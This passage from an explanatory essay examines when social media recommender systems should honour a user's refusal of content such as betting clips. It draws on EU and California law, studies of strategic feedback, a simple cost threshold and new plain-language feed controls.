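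The signal wouldn't help the betting user much, because it stops a platform from passing data to others for advertising, but the platform can still use its own record of Tuesday's ten views to rank its feed.

### New rules on engagement design

Other recent measures address viewing itself. In preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026, which Fabbri quotes, the Commission said that Meta hadn't adequately assessed the risks that features such as highly personalised recommendations pose to users' wellbeing. It said these features can put users' brains into "autopilot mode". If so, long viewing sessions are partly a product of the design, and a platform has less reason to weigh them against a user's refusal.

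The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would build a similar idea into consumer law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act would define continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". EU consumer law already restricts practices that lead people into transactional decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made. The betting user could then argue that autoplay distorted their decision to keep watching on Tuesday.

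The proposal would also let users turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). A separate article would ban interface designs that undermine compliance with the new rules, which might cover a feature that quietly turns itself back on after a user has switched it off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal still leaves too much to users. This is a fair objection, since many people don't know about the controls they already have. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

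California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data without a parent's consent, with an exception for what a minor has expressly asked to see, block or move down. Without that consent, a platform may therefore act on a teenager's request to block betting clips, but may not recommend more of them because the teenager finished watching ten. Meta and TikTok have challenged the law, and on 5 August 2026 a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California declined to grant them temporary relief (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*).

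### What makes a refusal enforceable

When a company must obey a refusal without weighing it against other interests, it is clear what the person refused, and someone outside the company can check whether the company complied.

| Refusal | What it covers | Can behaviour override it? | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR objection to direct marketing | Use of personal data for marketing | No | Ask the company what data it uses and see whether marketing still arrives |
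| Dutch users' choice of feed | Feeds based on profiling | No, under the 2025 order | Close the app and reopen it |
| Californian browser signal | Selling data, or sharing it for advertising | No | Record where the browser sends data |
| "Not interested" | Whatever the platform decides | Usually | Compare the feeds of many accounts |

The law is strict for other reasons too. A company that has to stop direct marketing loses some sales, while one that had to delete fraud records might put other customers at risk. But a court would struggle to write an order without a clear scope, and Bits of Freedom's months of testing show how much work it takes to check even a switch that anyone can see.

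By these standards, "Don't recommend channel" would be the easiest of YouTube's controls to make binding. A channel has a definite list of videos, so a single recommendation from it would be evidence of a breach unless the user had lifted the refusal. The subject of betting is harder to define, since a match report may mention the odds and a tipster may avoid the word "bet". A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring a platform to remove whatever its own classifier labels as betting and to publish how many betting clips the classifier misses.

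## When may later behaviour reopen a refusal?

Most refusals in a feed aren't legally binding, so the platform decides when to stop honouring them. If it never stops, it will eventually hide things from people who want them, because people press buttons by mistake and their tastes change. But the refusal button does very little if watching one refused clip is enough to cancel a refusal.

### The case for behaviour

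If refusals never expired and users could lift them only in a settings menu, someone who refused wedding videos after a broken engagement would still not see them three years later while planning a wedding, and might not remember refusing them. An accidental refusal would last just as long. Someone who pressed "Not interested" on a match report because they had already seen it could stop seeing other match reports, even though watching the first one suggests that they like them.

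A platform can also read a refusal too broadly. TikTok's keyword filters used to block only the words a user had typed, but TikTok has since added AI-powered filters that also catch similar words. *Social media's next evolution* (Ammon News, 2026) gives the example of a filter on "remodeling" that also covers "renovation". Such a filter could help the betting user, since a tipster couldn't get round it just by using a synonym. But a filter on "odds" might also hide posts about a team's chances of promotion. TikTok shows users which extra words it is filtering, and said at launch that they would later be able to deselect some.

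Even exact matching can hide too much. Meta's *User Control* proposes that vegetarians hide suggested posts containing words such as "meat" and "steak". This could also hide a recipe for meat-free lasagne. People rarely notice such errors because they don't see what a filter has removed.

An effective filter also removes the evidence that could be used to correct it. Once a platform removes betting clips from a user's feed, the user has none to watch or skip, so their viewing can't show that they have changed their mind. The platform has to rely on what they do elsewhere or ask them.

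### Pressing buttons to steer the feed

Some people press buttons to teach the algorithm, whatever they think of the item itself. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They analysed data from 657 people who listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip each one. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. In fact, the player chose songs at random from the same pool for everyone.

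People who had heard about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who had heard about listening time. Expecting personal recommendations at the end of the study also made people rate more songs and skip more of them within five seconds.

Cen and colleagues also asked participants whether they did this on real platforms. ChatGPT classified about 47% of the answers as a clear yes, averaged over ten runs whose results varied a good deal. One participant, who didn't want to be pigeonholed, wrote, "On YouTube I will like things I don't and dislike things I do". A platform that took this person's dislikes literally would hide things they enjoy.

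In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed people about their use of TikTok and found that nearly 60% deliberately curated their feeds. They recruited online survey workers, who may think about algorithms more than most people do. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) expects that users mostly do not act strategically.

Strategic feedback makes both refusals and viewing less reliable. One of Haupt's respondents watched videos from the "correct" category to the end even when they weren't interested. Another said that almost always getting sucked into certain videos signalled to TikTok that they liked them, although they mostly used the videos as background noise. Unlike most viewing, though, a button press is always meant to tell the platform something, unless it's accidental.

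*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives an example in which steering recommendations can leave both the user and the platform better off. The user likes some items in each of two groups but clicks only on the ones they like in one group, to get the platform to recommend from that group.

In Haupt and colleagues' model, steering can also lead people to give up things they enjoy. Users first choose what to watch while the platform is learning about them, then receive recommendations based on those choices. People with minority tastes may avoid popular content they like so that the platform doesn't mistake them for typical users. Similarly, a football fan who can't reliably refuse betting clips might stop watching popular football clips to avoid being recommended tipsters. This harm arises in the model even when the platform's goals match its users' exactly.

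One remedy they propose is an "automatic incognito mode", which lets people watch something without changing their recommendations. A platform could apply it by default to any subject the user has refused. The betting user could then finish ten clips on Tuesday without changing Wednesday's feed.

The platform's rules also influence how people behave. If it announced that watching could cancel a refusal, careful users would avoid refused clips they were only curious about, so the recorded views would come from a less typical group.

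### How sure should a platform be?

Mistaken, misread and strategic presses all make it less likely that a refused item is unwanted. To decide when that likelihood is low enough to show the item again, a platform has to weigh the error of showing an unwanted item against the error of withholding a wanted one.

Let p be the probability that the user doesn't want the item, c_u the cost to the user of seeing something unwanted, and c_m the cost of missing something wanted. Showing the item has an expected cost of p × c_u, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_m. The platform should therefore honour the refusal while:

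p × c_u > (1 − p) × c_m

which is the same as:

p > c_m ÷ (c_u + c_m)

Suppose seeing an unwanted betting clip is five times as bad as missing a wanted one. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. The chance that the clips were unwanted was 41% even in the estimate that counted Tuesday's ten views as independent evidence, so the refusal stays in force.

This decision can reverse when an unwanted video is less bad relative to a missed one. Kaplan and colleagues chose cooking as a topic for their TikTok audit partly because it is fairly innocuous, while some people consider sports betting content harmful. If an unwanted cooking video is only as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 50%, and the same 41% estimate means that the platform should show cooking videos again. With that estimate, the decision changes when an unwanted video is about 1.4 times as bad as a missed one.

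The table shows how many completed views would reopen a refusal if the system counted each view separately. It uses the same assumptions as before about how informative presses and views are.

| Cost of seeing an unwanted clip ÷ cost of missing a wanted one | Honour the refusal while the chance that the clip is unwanted exceeds | Views needed to reopen the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 18 |
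| 5 | 17% | 14 |
| 1 | 50% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 5 |

Treating an unwanted clip as 20 times as bad as a missed wanted one, instead of equally bad, only doubles the number of views needed to bring the clips back, and a person can easily watch 18 short clips in an evening. The higher ratio therefore gives little protection if the system counts each view in a long session as separate evidence. If it counts Tuesday's ten views as one, the chance that the clips are unwanted is 93.5%, and it should bring them back only if missing a wanted clip is more than 14 times as bad as seeing an unwanted one.

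Later behaviour is a much stronger reason to reopen a refusal when refusals are unreliable and views are spread out. The earlier calculation assumed that a refusal was 20 times as likely if the user didn't want the clips. Suppose that slips, "seen it already" presses and steering are common enough to reduce this to 4, and that the user watches ten clips on ten different days, with autoplay off. If those views are independent, the chance that the clips are unwanted falls to 12%, and the platform should show them even at a cost ratio of 5.

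That ratio can't apply to everything in a feed, because the platform would then show only clips with at least an 83% chance of being welcome. An unwelcome clip on a subject the user has never mentioned wastes a few seconds. If the user has asked not to see that subject, the clip may also tempt or upset them, and it gives them reason to think the button doesn't work. A refusal therefore makes a clip on that subject more likely to be unwanted, and more harmful if it is.

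The formula includes only costs to the user. If a platform added its own lost advertising revenue to c_m, it could justify overriding almost any refusal.

### What should count as lifting a refusal?

The formula treats later behaviour only as evidence, but some behaviour is also an instruction. If the betting user searches for "betting tips", the platform should show them betting tips. It doesn't have to conclude that they want more betting tips in their feed later, when they haven't searched for anything.

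A sensible rule is that a later act lifts only the part of the refusal that the user has asked to lift:

| What the user does later | What the platform may show again |
|---|---|
| Searches for betting tips | Betting clips in those search results |
| Follows a tipster | That tipster's posts |
| Unblocks a tipster | That tipster's posts, if no wider refusal covers them |
| Removes "betting" from a list of refused topics | Betting clips generally |
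| Finishes betting clips that the feed served | Nothing yet, though the platform may have reason to ask |

Passive viewing comes last because the user didn't ask for anything, and the platform chose to serve the clips after Sunday's refusal. If those views could cancel the refusal, a platform could ignore a refusal and then use the resulting views to justify doing so. Something like this has already happened on TikTok, where refused topics sometimes returned after accounts resumed watching them. Kaplan and colleagues quote TikTok's advice that the best way to curate the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app".

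Later viewing can still narrow a refusal if the platform had to guess its scope. If someone presses "Not interested" on a tipster's clip and then happily watches a statistician discuss the odds, the platform can reasonably conclude that they objected to the tipster. But if they typed "betting" into a list of topics to avoid, they stated the scope themselves, and watching the statistician doesn't narrow it.

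The widest refusals cover recommendation itself. Instagram, for example, introduced an opt-out for American teenagers, which Hutchinson reports is the first part of a settlement over social media harms. A teenager who opts out and then spends an hour watching posts from followed accounts has given no sign of wanting algorithmic recommendations back.

A deliberate act can also be a lapse. Someone trying to stop gambling may search for betting tips at midnight and regret it in the morning. If the search affects only its own results, it at least won't fill the next day's feed with gambling content. When a user removes a topic-wide refusal, the platform could also delay the change until the following morning, much as changes to the phone limits in Allcott's experiment took effect the next day. The delay would only be a nuisance if the refused topic were something like cooking videos.

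### How long should a refusal last?

Some refusals, such as one meant to avoid spoilers, have an obvious end. A refusal of gambling may have none, and the user may not know at first whether they will ever want to lift it.

One option is to let refusals fade. Suppose a system halved the weight of a refusal every three months, measured on a logarithmic scale. A refusal that began as evidence of 20 to 1 would fall to 4.5 to 1 after three months and 2.1 to 1 after six. If wrongly showing something and wrongly withholding it were equally bad, three separate views would outweigh the refusal after six months, compared with nine at the start. Fading suits someone who was tired of a song, but not someone who is still trying not to gamble, because their reason for refusing is as strong as it was.

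A system could also end refusals that the user no longer seems to need. YouTube has a similar rule for requests. Users in the United States can type a prompt, such as a wish for short guided meditations, to get a custom feed, and the prompt expires after 30 days of inactivity. This does little harm, since someone who has stopped opening a meditation feed probably won't miss it. The same rule would make no sense for refusals. If a filter on betting works, the user sees no betting clips and has no reason to touch the setting, so the rule would be most likely to end the refusals that work best.

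How long a refusal lasts should probably depend on what the user said. When someone has named a subject they don't want, the refusal should last until they lift it or until a date they chose. A single button press with no explanation can count for less over time, because it's unclear what the user meant. People forget what they have refused, so permanent refusals need to appear in a visible list where users can remove them.

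### Refusing in words

Since 2025, several platforms have introduced controls that let people name subjects, and some of these controls have a fixed duration:

| Control | What the user can ask for | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's Manage Topics | More or less of a listed topic, set with a slider | No end date announced |
| Instagram's Your Algorithm | More or less of any topic the user types | No end date announced |
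| Threads' Dear Algo | More or less of a subject, in a public post | Three days |
| Threads' Your Algo | The same, in private | One, three or seven days |
| YouTube's custom feeds | A separate feed that matches a typed description | Until the prompt has been inactive for 30 days |

Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook added a chatbot prompt in October 2026 that lets users add or remove interests. YouTube's feature initially gave each user one custom feed, and Social Media Today describes an expansion to as many as eight.

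In a June 2026 post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained what had made such controls possible. Ranking systems store posts as coordinates on a kind of map, with similar posts close together. People couldn't read those coordinates, and Mosseri wrote that with such a system "you don't really get to tell it what you want". Language models can now describe a cluster of posts in ordinary words, so users can see what the system has inferred they like and correct it.

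This improves on "Not interested" because the user decides what the refusal covers. Typing "betting" shows that they didn't just dislike one tipster. The system still has to decide which posts count as betting. Instagram also labels some recommended posts with the interest behind them, such as "From Running", and lets users click the label to change their preferences. That would help a user who sees a label for an interest they have already refused, but labels can't show what a filter has wrongly hidden.

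Users still can't tell Instagram everything they might want to. Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that Instagram's tool doesn't let people ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that tests later that month also left out some of users' biggest requests. Mosseri says Instagram is working on support for requests about people, moods and types of content.

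The controls on Threads are much better suited to avoiding spoilers than gambling content. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that users write "Dear Algo" and their request in a public post. Each request lasts three days, so a user who wanted to keep betting out of their feed for a year would have to post about 122 times, telling everyone who read the posts that they were avoiding it. The later private version lasts seven days, so it would take about 52 requests. People can also apply someone else's request to their own feed by reposting it, so reposting one as a joke may change what they see. However, users can view their active requests and remove them early, as Social Media Today notes.

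Little public evidence shows how well any of these controls work, since the audits of YouTube and TikTok didn't cover them. PPC Land reports that Meta didn't disclose how much weight a Dear Algo request gets relative to other signals, how the system handles conflicting requests, or what happens after the three days. YouTube says it is monitoring how custom feeds affect views, watch time and revenue, none of which would show whether the videos match what people typed.

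YouTube also adds videos watched in a custom feed to the user's ordinary watch history, where they may influence the main recommendations. Someone who makes a separate feed to keep poker away from everything else could therefore find more poker on the home page. Haupt's incognito mode would prevent this.

Kaplan's method of copying accounts could test typed refusals directly. Researchers could give several accounts the same history of watching betting clips, type "less betting" on half of them, and then have every account finish each betting clip that appeared. Comparing the two groups' feeds would show how much a typed refusal reduces betting clips when the account keeps watching them.

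### Asking again

The platform could ask the betting user whether they still want betting kept out, for how long, and whether they meant all betting or one tipster. More viewing can't settle these questions. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* argues that such two-way communication should increase trust and give people less reason to manipulate the system. For example, listeners who could ask for more variety wouldn't have to mark a song they enjoy as disliked.

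Each question also interrupts the user. If Tuesday's views count as one piece of evidence, there is a 6.5% chance that the user wants betting clips. An answer that settled the matter for the next 20 clips would therefore prevent the user from missing at most 1.3 wanted clips on average (20 × 0.065). Asking is worthwhile if the interruption is no worse than missing one wanted clip.

If the user says no, and this answer is as informative as the original refusal, the chance that they want the clips falls to about 0.35%. Asking a second time would then save at most 0.07, so the platform should stop asking unless something else changes.

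A platform could instead test the refusal by showing a betting clip in the feed without asking. With the cost ratio of 5, the expected cost is about 4.7, far more than that of a brief question, and the platform would learn only whether the user watched one more clip.

A prompt between two betting clips at midnight reaches the user in the situation the refusal may have been meant to guard against. The platform would do better to ask the next afternoon, away from the clips, and to make both answers equally easy to choose. It could ask sooner if the user searches for betting tips or follows a tipster, because either action might show a change of mind.

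Repeated prompts become pressure when a "no" only delays the next one. If someone who doesn't want betting clips has a 5% chance of agreeing to each prompt, through tiredness or a careless tap, and the platform asks every week until they agree, the chance that they agree within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. With monthly prompts, it is 46%. The chance would fall to 5% if the platform had to wait a year before asking again, as Californian businesses generally must after a privacy opt-out.
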